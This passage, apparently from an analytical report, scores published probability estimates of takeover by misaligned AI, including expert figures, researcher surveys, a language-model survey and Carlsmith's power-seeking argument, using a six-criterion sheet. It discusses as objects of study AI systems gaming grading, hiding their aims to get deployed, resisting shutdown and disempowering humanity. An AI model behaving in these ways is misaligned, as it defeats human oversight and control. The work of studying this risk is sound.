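The Source criterion is new, although the Dutch matrix for assumptions already had a criterion for the analyst's own views and interests. Many AI probabilities come from conversations, whereas emissions figures usually come from a report with authors and workings. In a 2014 interview, for example, the researcher Stuart Armstrong first gave humanity a two-thirds chance of surviving AI, then adjusted it to 50%, or 60% for AI in general. Aird's database lists the risk as "50, 40, or 33%", and Aird couldn't tell whether Armstrong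 meant extinction or something broader.

A high Source score shows that an author has explained their reasoning openly, but the reasoning may still be bad. The sheet includes this criterion because nobody can score the others with much confidence without seeing the reasoning. Unpublished reasoning counts as absent. An employee of an AI company may have excellent evidence from unreleased models, but a reader who can't examine it has to rely on the employee's word.

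A survey doesn't score well for Peer acceptance just because many people filled it in, especially if their own answers differ widely.

### When the event has never happened

Validation is the hardest criterion to transfer. Emissions modellers can wait a year and measure the emissions, but AI takeover forecasters have no past takeovers to compare their estimates with. Beard and colleagues quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions are "not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once".

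Waiting for the outcome wouldn't help much either. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of takeover by 2100 at 0.4%, another puts it at 25%, and no takeover happens. The first forecaster gave that outcome a probability of 99.6% and the second gave it 75%, a ratio of about 1.3, so after more than seventy years the result would favour the first forecaster only slightly. People may also have avoided a takeover because they took the second forecaster seriously.

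Validation on this sheet therefore tests the method, by checking how well it has worked on other questions whose outcomes are now known. The more those questions resemble the one about takeover, the higher the score. Success at predicting short-term AI milestones might be some evidence about the quality of a person's long-term forecasts, but Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to work out how much. They also report that superforecasters were significantly less successful at forecasting more than 12 months ahead. A good record on one-year questions therefore earns a 1 for a claim about 2100. A record on AI questions that took many years to resolve might earn a 2 or even a 3. A 4 would require a record on catastrophes of the same kind, which no estimate of AI takeover can have.

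The absence of past disasters is also weaker evidence than it looks. If an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4% chance of hitting Earth in any year, there is about a 67% chance that none will hit in a century (0.996 to the power of 100). An analyst with only that century of data could easily conclude that the risk is close to zero. Beard and colleagues recommend also counting near misses, such as asteroids of that size that passed close by. The record is further biased for the worst disasters, because nobody would be alive to record one that killed everybody.

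Few estimates could score well on both Empirical basis and Fit to the event. Researchers can directly measure how often an AI model deceives its users by running thousands of tests, but deceiving a user falls far short of taking over the world. Asking experts about takeover itself fits the event exactly but yields only educated guesses. A high score on one criterion shouldn't distract from a low score on the other.

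### Rules for using the sheet

Before scoring anything, the assessor writes down the event, the date and the conditions. Baum's reply gives a good reason to be strict about this. An existential catastrophe is an event whose severity passes some threshold, so for any single hazard:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(event) × P(severity above the threshold, given the event)

Beard and colleagues set the threshold for existential catastrophe at the collapse of civilisation. GCRI objects that most of the studies they surveyed didn't estimate the chance of passing that threshold. An estimate of the probability of nuclear war, for example, doesn't include the probability that civilisation would collapse afterwards.

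The event of concern here is takeover by misaligned AI. An estimate loses points under Fit if it is clearly about a different event, such as human extinction, and under Source if the event is unclear. It also loses points under Source if it gives no date or leaves an assumption unstated, such as that someone will build very capable AI at all.

The scores apply to a claim, not to the person who made it. According to Beard and colleagues, people often agree more readily with one well-known individual than with a group judgement that includes that individual's view, and biases are especially troublesome when a figure has someone's name attached. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, estimated in 2019 that failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%. Aird also quotes his warning: "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number." Christiano's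 expertise is not a reason to give that figure a good score for Method. If he published a worked calculation, it would be a new claim with its own scores.

High and low estimates have to meet the same standard. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about 10% over the following century. James Fodor, responding to the book, put it at 0.05%, 200 times lower, though he considered only one route to catastrophe. Ord warned readers that his numbers were meant to show the right order of magnitude and weren't completely objective. Fodor wrote that his "should not be taken very seriously" and that he gave them largely to show how far he disagreed with Ord. An assessor who treats one warning as modesty and the other as guesswork is judging the estimates by their conclusions. One way to catch this is to score everything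 else with the number covered.

The profile comes before the grade because a total can hide a zero for Validation. The grade is the sum of the six scores divided by 24, rounded to one digit. Even a pure guess can score 4 for Source and 4 for Fit if its author asks a precise question and fully discloses how little the guess rests on. With zeros for everything else, it gets 8 out of 24, or 0.3, so a grade of that size may mean only that the author was honest and asked the right question. The scores are weighted equally for convenience, and Beard and colleagues say that their own four criteria may matter more or less depending on the purpose.

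Where reasonable readers could choose different cells, the score is a range, such as 1–2. Adding up the low ends gives the bottom of the grade's range, and adding up the high ends gives the top. Beard and colleagues similarly gave some methods split ratings and marked the ratings they were less sure of. All the scores are illustrative judgements, and readers who disagree with one can change it and redo the sum.

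### Scoring an asteroid impact

An asteroid impact shows what a strong profile looks like. Astronomers estimate that an asteroid at least a kilometre wide hits Earth about once every 500,000 years on average. They have found roughly 95% of the nearby ones, and none of those is on course to hit in the next century. The remaining risk over 100 years is then about:

(100 / 500,000) × 0.05 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

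Suppose a survey team publishes this estimate with its workings and its funding.

| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 4 | Named team, defined size and period, full calculation, declared funding |
| Method | 4 | Astronomers constantly check predicted orbits against later observations |
| Empirical basis | 3 | Telescope observations, though sizes often come from brightness and the undiscovered share is inferred |
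| Peer acceptance | 3–4 | Wide agreement on the approach, some argument over the exact rate |
| Fit to the event | 4 | The event of concern is the impact itself |
| Validation | 3 | Craters on the Moon and Earth give a separate record of past impacts |

The total is 21–22 out of 24, for a grade of 0.9. This agrees with Beard and colleagues, who rated the use of large scientific models, including astronomers' models of near-Earth objects, High for rigour. The grade doesn't depend on the probability being tiny. If astronomers found a large asteroid on a collision course, the probability would jump towards 1, but the profile would hardly change.

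If the event of concern is instead existential catastrophe, Fit drops from 4 to 2, because an impact is a related but different event. The grade falls only to 0.8, which is far too high for an estimate that doesn't address whether humanity would survive.

To answer the new question, an analyst has to multiply the chance of impact by the chance that humanity never recovers. Aird lists Ord's estimate of about 1 in 1,000,000 for existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet by 2120. If the risk of impact is 1 in 100,000, that implies roughly a one-in-ten chance that such an impact would do permanent, civilisation-ending damage. No industrial society has been through one, so estimates of the chance of recovery depend on models of darkened skies and failed harvests, and on judgement about how people would cope.

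A report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gives a similar figure, 1.3 in 1,000,000, for an impact that ends human life or causes a collapse without recovery. Aird cautions that many of the people in the database had probably seen one another's estimates, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Under the weak-link rule, the grade for existential catastrophe cannot exceed the grade for the survival factor, however well astronomers can estimate the chance of an impact.

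## Numbers stated by individuals and collected in surveys

The simplest way to get a probability of AI takeover is to ask someone. Paul Christiano, who said he had made up his 10% in 2019, gave a more careful answer in an April 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*. He split the question into several outcomes and defined "powerful AI" as AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
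|---|---|
| AI systems built by humans take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but smarter AI that they build does | 7% |
| Any AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die in the same period for other reasons, such as war | 9% |
| Most humans die in that period, for any reason | 20% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
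| Humanity's future is irreversibly ruined | 46% |

Depending on the definition, Christiano's "p(doom)" is 20%, 22% or 46%. The last figure is the sum of 22%, 9% and 15%. The 20% for mass death and the 22% for takeover are close only by coincidence, since half of the takeover probability comes from scenarios without mass death, and nearly half of the mass-death probability comes from scenarios without takeover.

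Christiano called these numbers best guesses and said he might answer the same question with 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another. Only the 15% estimate had much to do with his daily work, and he advised readers not to defer even to that.

In November 2026 he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Nobody can work out how far his view has moved from the 22% he gave in 2023, which had no deadline, because people call both 10% and 60% a "high risk" when the outcome is a catastrophe.

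### Tracing well-known figures

Other well-known figures also look different when checked against what the speaker said. On BBC Radio 4 in December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of human extinction within 30 years at 10–20%. In a session with the AI evaluation group METR that June, he had put his own estimate above 50% and explained that he quotes a lower figure because other people who know the subject think the risk is smaller. His published number therefore partly reflects other people's estimates, though taking them into account may be a sensible way to form a belief.

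Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a range of 10–25% on *The Logan Bartlett Show*, a podcast, in October 2023. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his description of the event as "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". His range combined the danger from the models themselves with the danger from people and countries misusing them, so takeover by misaligned AI could account for most of it or very little. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, spoke in 2023 of a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", an equally broad outcome.

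Lists of these estimates usually put Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, above 95%. His March 2023 essay in *Time* gives no percentage. He wrote that if anyone builds superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. This claim is conditional, so someone could agree with it and still put the overall risk at 20% if they expected governments to stop the technology in time.

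At the other end, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives Yann LeCun's figure as "effectively zero", and *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives it as below 0.01%. Lists often add that he thinks the risk is lower than that of an asteroid. The chance of a kilometre-wide asteroid hitting Earth in the next century is about 0.001%, so the comparison implies a figure at least ten times lower than 0.01%. LeCun called the idea that AI threatens humanity "complete B.S." in the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2024, but he gave no number.

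More recent figures have the same gaps. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. The source is a cryptocurrency news site. Quoting the 70% without those assumptions would change its meaning.

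Many of these speakers, including those who earn their living reducing the risk, also have a stake in the answer. Simon Fraser University's chart *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* marks everyone who leads or co-founded a company building frontier AI. The chart describes the mark as an observation about professional constraints, not an accusation of dishonesty. It is hard to say which way these constraints bias the estimates. Company leaders might play the danger down to reassure regulators, or play it up because it makes their product sound powerful.

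### Scoring a bare figure and a reasoned one

Amodei's range and Christiano's 22% get the following scores for takeover by misaligned AI.

| Criterion | Amodei, 10–25% | Christiano, 22% | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1 | 2 | Amodei's event is vague; Christiano defines his but gives little of the reasoning behind each number |
| Method | 0 | 1 | Christiano's breakdown is improvised, but a reader can follow it |
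| Empirical basis | 1 | 1 | Educated guesses |
| Peer acceptance | 1 | 1–2 | Experts disagree widely, and Amodei's claim is too loose to accept or reject |
| Fit to the event | 2 | 4 | Amodei includes misuse and conflict; Christiano asks about takeover itself |
| Validation | 0 | 0 | Nobody has checked either way of estimating against outcomes |
| Total out of 24 | 5 | 9–10 | |
| Grade | 0.2 | 0.4 | |

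Amodei may well have better evidence than Christiano had, since he sees models before the public does, but unpublished evidence does not count toward the grade.

LeCun's "below 0.01%" gets the same scores as Amodei's range. He has often explained why he thinks current systems are far from human intelligence and why engineers could build safe ones, but these arguments support a low probability but no particular number. To justify a figure below one in 10,000, he would need to show why he is so confident that the arguments are right.

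Christiano's grade is twice Amodei's. Nearly all of the extra points are for saying clearly what he meant, and none are for evidence about AI.

### Asking 2,778 researchers

In a survey, researchers can ask many people the same question in the same words. For their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names of people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. They found 18,459 working email addresses and offered $50 for completing a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. They received replies from 2,778 people, or 15%.

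All respondents were meant to answer a general question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each also saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

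| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

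The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers.

The fourth row is hard to reconcile with the first. An "extremely bad" outcome should include extinction and permanent disempowerment, and respondents had to assume that very capable AI exists, which ought to raise the probability. Yet the mean is only 9%, compared with 16.2% for the narrower outcome without that assumption. The groups again overlap, since nearly everyone answered the general question. Dividing 100% among five outcomes probably made respondents' extreme answers lower. If so, the question format lowered the mean by almost half.

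Answers about timing depended on the format even more. Half the respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed dates. The 50% date was 17 years away under the first format and 34 years away under the second. When the question was about automating every *occupation* rather than every task, the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2116. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the survey "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". Grace and colleagues concede that if small changes in wording change the answers a lot, even the combined answer to a single question may not be an accurate guide.

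Changing how the question was asked had a much bigger effect in an experiment with college graduates. Researchers on the 2022 forecasting tournament showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The estimates of existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower than with the ordinary question. If AI researchers respond like those graduates, their 5% could reflect a belief that the probability is tiny.

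Katja Grace doubts that respondents who answered 5% meant a far smaller number. In a list of replies to the survey's critics, published on 31 October 2025, she points out that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would type 5 (Grace, 2025). Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which can hardly be attempts at a minuscule number. She adds that she knows of only one observation of the effect. Her argument about rounding seems right, but the graduates' answers changed because of the examples they saw, and nobody has tried the same examples on AI researchers.

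Grace and colleagues also report that the median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the forecast for machines that can do every task moved 13 years closer in the 14 months between the last two surveys. Perhaps researchers thought the danger and the timing were unrelated, or perhaps 5% is what many people write when they mean "unlikely, but not negligible".

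Press reports left out still more detail. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in January 2024 were all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The survey question also covered disempowerment that leaves people alive. Grace admits that the survey can't separate the two outcomes, and that some respondents mentioned dangers other than extinction in their written comments.

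### Did worried researchers answer more often?

With 85% of the people contacted not replying, the result could be wrong if concern about AI made people more willing to take part. In January 2024, in the discussion beneath *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Christiano asked how large the bias might be and offered an example. Suppose worried researchers were three times as likely to answer. If a share *s* of all researchers puts the risk at 10% or more, their share of the replies would be:

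3s / (3s + 1 − s)

Setting this equal to the survey's roughly 40% gives s = 18%. The real share would then be less than half the published one, but still nearly a fifth of the field.

Grace replies first that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything, and extinction was first mentioned on the third page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. The medians would have stayed at 5% even if the missing people had all been the least worried.

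Grace and colleagues also looked up the careers of 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't. People in industry were 61% as common among those who answered. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, so reaching more of them would probably have raised the result. But career data can't show whether worried people within each group were more likely to reply.

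Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to take a 15-minute survey to promote their views on it, so campaigners can't be the reason for the 5%.

This makes the survey a more credible record of what AI researchers think, but less useful as evidence about AI. That group includes anyone who answered "I can't remember thinking about this". If people who can't remember thinking about the question give the same median as everyone else, their expertise probably contributed little to it. Respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal about the question gave a higher median, 9%. Thinking about it may have made them more worried, or they may have thought about it more because they were already worried.

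A 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size, as AI Impacts points out, but the sample can still be biased. Grace acknowledges that her team could do more to check for this, for example by paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether their answers differ. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues in which 524 of 2,652 researchers (20%) took part and the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%.

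Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both also fund work on AI risk, funded the 2023 survey. Grace replies that such funding is easy to find, so her team has little reason to please any funder, and that the team spent much of the money on paying respondents in order to reduce bias.

In her list of replies, she promised results from a 2024 survey "soon". AI Impacts has since published them as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. It calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, although 2,778 people had answered the previous year's.

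### Do AI experts know the arguments?

Field tried to find out why people hold such opinions. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and 111 (10%) replied. He asked how well they knew various concepts and whether they agreed with nine statements. He didn't ask for a probability, so the survey contains no estimate to grade.

One of the concepts was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek some of the same things, such as avoiding being switched off. Many arguments for takeover depend on it. Yet 63% of the experts had either never heard of it or had only heard the name. For the "alignment problem", the figure was 33%. (The paper's summary says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which doesn't agree with its own table.)

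The experts' answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. The other saw future AI as an agent that would develop its own drives. The least worried experts were the least familiar with the safety concepts, and Field concludes that better teaching of the basics should come first.

That conclusion goes further than the data. People who know a field's vocabulary tend to believe its claims whether or not the claims are true, as with astrology. Only about ten of the 111 were safety researchers, and most of those came from a Cambridge fellowship to which Field himself belonged. They were also slightly less familiar than the others with the standard machine-learning concepts on his list, so a sceptic could argue instead that the people who worry don't know enough about how AI works.

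Still, Field's result matters for scoring the larger AI Impacts survey, which contacted much the same kind of people. If most of them had never encountered one of the main arguments for takeover, their answers, whether high or low, can't reflect a judgement on whether that argument is sound.

### Asking people who already worry

The 59 people who answered the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders knew the arguments, but their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%, and the middle half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%.

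Selection bias is much stronger in this survey than anything critics have alleged about AI Impacts. The organisers invited people to a summit on existential risk, and few people who thought the risk was 0.1% would attend. They published only the answers that respondents agreed to share, which they acknowledge adds further bias. One commenter complained that some attendees had read memos by prominent figures before answering. The organisers replied that many had probably filled in the survey before reading any. Other commenters argued that the guest list omitted or underrepresented whole schools of thought, including some of the most pessimistic.

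This doesn't mean the attendees are wrong. Like doctors who specialise in a disease, they think about their subject more than most people do. But those doctors find out over the years which of their predictions about patients were right, while the attendees have had no such feedback on takeover.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people surveyed both before and after the Harvard event. They heard a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and then a 35-minute conversation in which the moderator, Greg Kestin, raised counterarguments. The typical answer had been 40–60% beforehand, and within about an hour the median rose to the 60–80% band. Confidence also rose. Among people who knew a little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described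 experts, eight kept the same estimate and two lowered theirs.

The shift shows how readily newcomers revise these numbers, though it isn't evidence of irrationality, since good arguments should change minds. If the organisers had polled only at the end, they would have reported 70% instead of 50% for the same people on the same evening.

### Are 241 language models 241 witnesses?

Kauk's survey of 241 language models produced a risk estimate of about 10%. It avoided most non-response bias because models don't skip surveys for lack of time or interest, and 97% of his requests returned valid answers. He asked each model five times at every available setting, and the average of the five runs was fairly stable.

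But a stable answer can be stably copied. If the models are repeating published expert polls, anyone who averaged them with the human surveys would be counting the humans twice. Statisticians have a formula for this kind of overlap. If *n* estimates have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between the models' errors is 0.5, the 241 models are equivalent to 241 / 121, or about two, independent opinions. At a correlation of 0.9, they are equivalent to barely more than one. These correlations are invented, since nobody can measure the errors without knowing the right answer, but models that learned from much the same text could easily have errors this strongly correlated.

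Two of Kauk's findings don't look like the result of simple copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher answers, with the estimate for a typical model rising from 7% at the lowest prices to about 13% at the highest. Models that reasoned for longer gave roughly the same best guess but a higher worst case. Better self-knowledge could explain this, but expensive models might also just remember more of what worried experts have written.

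Echo is the better explanation for now, but Kauk suggests a test that could distinguish between the two. A developer could train a model without any published estimates of AI risk and then ask it the question. If it still answered 10%, the echo explanation would be much weaker.

The formula also applies to people. Researchers read the same papers, attend the same conferences and see the same headlines, so their errors may be correlated. If the correlation is only 0.1, the 1,321 answers to the main question carry about as much information as ten independent answers.

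### What a larger sample buys

The standard error of the mean for those 1,321 answers is about 0.6 percentage points. To halve it, Grace and colleagues would need four times as many answers. Suppose, though, that AI researchers as a group put the risk five points higher than the evidence warrants. The typical total error is then:

√(5² + 0.6²) = 5.04 points

With four times as many answers, the error falls to 5.01 points. Nearly all of it would remain however many people answered. The same would be true if the answers were five points too low.

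The score for Empirical basis would still be 1 even if all 18,459 researchers with working addresses had answered. A full response would remove sampling error and non-response bias from the measure of what this group believed in 2023, but those beliefs would still be educated guesses about an event nobody has observed.

| Criterion | AI researchers, 5% | Summit attendees, 25% | Language models, 10% |
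|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 2–3 | 2 | 2–3 |
| Method | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Empirical basis | 1 | 1 | 0–1 |
| Peer acceptance | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fit to the event | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Validation | 0–1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 24 | 9–11 | 7 | 5–7 |
| Grade | 0.4–0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2–0.3 |

The researchers' survey scores best for Method because Grace and colleagues contacted everyone they could from a defined group, tested the questions beforehand and checked for bias afterwards. Its Method score can't exceed 2 because experts dispute whether a survey can measure this kind of risk. A journal has reviewed the survey's methods, but researchers still disagree about the number, so Peer acceptance is also limited to 2. Source gets a range because the organisers published their methods and data, but the respondents gave no reasons and the question has no deadline.

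All three surveys score 2 for Fit because their questions also count catastrophes that don't involve a takeover by misaligned AI. The wording about human inability to control AI is a closer fit and would score 3. The researchers' median for that wording is 10% rather than 5%.

The researchers score 0–1 on validation because they also predicted nearer events, some of which can now be checked. They expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could produce theorems worth publishing. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* notes that by October 2026 OpenAI was already releasing a collection of manuscripts to accompany its announcement of AI progress in mathematics. The theorem forecast looks decades too late, which counts against the method, but an error about timing is weak evidence about whether the same people rate the danger too high or too low.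 Respondents also received their $50 whether or not they were right, whereas forecasting tournaments reward accuracy.

Christiano's 22% has about the same grade as the survey of 2,778 researchers. The survey scores higher on Method and perhaps Validation, but his estimate gains two points because it is for exactly the right event. Neither is based on observations of AI systems that a reader could inspect.

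## Estimates built from a chain of argument

Neither Christiano nor the surveyed researchers showed how they got from evidence to a number. Some analysts try to do this by listing the events that would all have to happen before AI took over. They estimate how likely each event is if the earlier ones have happened, and then multiply. For two events A and B, the rule is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

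Suppose a traveller will miss a flight if, and only if, the train is late and the taxi queue is long. The train is late on 30% of days, and the queue is long on half of those days, so the chance of missing the flight is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. The second number has to be a *conditional probability*, here the probability of a long queue on days when the train is late. The queue might be long on only 20% of all days, but it is long more often when the train is late because a late train drops everyone at the taxi rank at once. Multiplying 0.3 by 20% instead would give 6%, which is too low.

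### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith set out the best-known chain of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy. The argument concerns "APS systems" (advanced, planning and strategically aware), which beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people.

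| Premise | What has to happen by 2070, given the rows above | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
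| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. A takeover is complete at the Disempowerment row, so his probability of takeover is the product of the first five numbers, 5.4%.

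He gives reasons for most of the numbers. He leaves a 20% chance that the Incentives premise is false because collections of specialised systems might do the work without any of them planning strategically. On Alignment difficulty, he expects fully safe objectives to be very hard to produce, but he thinks ordinary testing would expose many dangerous systems before anyone deployed them. A system could hide its aims, but only if it cared about being deployed and nobody caught it. On High-impact failures, he expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings, but he is pessimistic about careless developers and international cooperation. On Disempowerment, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and that people might still get the systems under control. He admits he hadn't thought much about the last premise.

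Carlsmith also tried low and high values for the premises, which gave totals from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. One way to get close to 10% is to raise the probabilities in the first two rows. AI companies now build and sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so both premises have become much easier to accept. If both were certain and the other four numbers stayed the same, the product would be 9.9%.

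### What the reviewers said

Open Philanthropy published reviews of the report by twelve people, whose totals run from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The median is about 3%. These six show how they arrived at such different answers:

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
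| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | None | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Wallace and the software engineer both arrive at 2%, but for very different reasons, which the final figure alone would not show. Wallace doubts that anyone will build APS systems by 2070, and thinks that people who know how to build them will probably also understand their goals. The engineer thinks the systems are nearly certain to be built and that safe ones are hard to make, but trusts people to learn from early accidents. If somebody built an APS system next year, Wallace would have to raise his estimate a lot, while the engineer would barely have to change his.

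The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters to review the same report. Their medians were higher than Carlsmith's for Timelines (80%), Incentives (90%) and Alignment difficulty (58%), but much lower for the last three premises (25%, 5% and 40%). Their overall median was 1%. Most of them evidently accepted that dangerous AI could well exist but doubted that it would defeat everybody.

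### Scoring the premises

Each premise gets its own profile on the scoring sheet. Fit to the event is defined slightly differently for a premise, as how closely it matches a step that every takeover by misaligned AI would have to go through.

| Premise | Source | Method | Empirical basis | Peer acceptance | Fit | Validation | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.5 |
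| Incentives | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 0.5 |
| Alignment difficulty | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0.4 |
| High-impact failures | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 0.4 |
| Disempowerment | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 0.4 |
| Catastrophe | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0.3 |

Carlsmith is open about his reasoning and discloses that he and most of his friends and colleagues worry about AI. Even his best-explained premises lose a point for Source because they use loose phrases like "much harder", as he acknowledges. Timelines loses another point because the reasoning is in other Open Philanthropy reports, and the last two premises each lose another because he says little to explain their probabilities of 40% and 95%.

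The Timelines premise has the best evidence because forecasters can draw on trends in computing power and compare their forecasts with actual progress. Alignment difficulty and High-impact failures depend on more contested material. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that both of these premises need a very strong version of instrumental convergence, in which AI systems would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Showing that power would help them reach many different goals, or even that they would seek some power, isn't enough. Thorstad gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

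Thorstad accepts that training can produce the wrong goals. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. But he thinks such examples come from systems too simple to tell us much about highly intelligent ones. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. That is also weak evidence, because a chatbot can give the right answer to a hypothetical question without acting on it when it has real power. Tests of how models behave are more informative.

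Alexander Turner and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for power-seeking in 2021. They proved that, in a simplified model, an agent usually does better by keeping its options open. Shutting down leaves it with no options, so for most sets of rewards it does better by staying on. "Most" here means that if you take any set of rewards and shuffle them among the possible outcomes, most of the shuffled versions favour staying on. Thorstad objects that training doesn't shuffle an agent's values at random. A person who would rather help an old lady cross the road than rob her did not come close to having the opposite preference, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her.

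Thorstad's objections make a high probability harder to defend, but they don't justify any particular low one. His review of Carlsmith put Alignment difficulty at 0.1%. To defend that figure, he would need evidence that nearly every attractive way of building these systems makes them safe, or at least that safe systems are hardly any harder to build than unsafe ones. His estimate should score no higher for Empirical basis than Carlsmith's estimate of 40% does.

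Disempowerment scores 0 for Empirical basis because nobody has seen a society try to recover control from AI systems that had already done trillions of dollars of damage. Carlsmith considers such struggles "difficult to analyze in any detail", since so many people and feedback loops would affect them. Catastrophe also scores 0, because whether the loss of human power would ruin the future depends partly on what has value, which no measurement could settle. One reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, gave Catastrophe a probability of 50%, partly because the AI systems' values might be better than ours.

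Under the weak-link rule, the product can't have a better grade than its worst factor, so the 5.4% for takeover gets 0.4 and the 5.1% for existential catastrophe gets 0.3. Christiano's 22% also got 0.4, with only a few lines of explanation. Carlsmith's report contains far more argument, but its estimate for Disempowerment is still a guess. His revised figure of more than 10% is a separate claim, and it would lose points for Source because readers can't see which premises he changed.

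### Which premise matters most?

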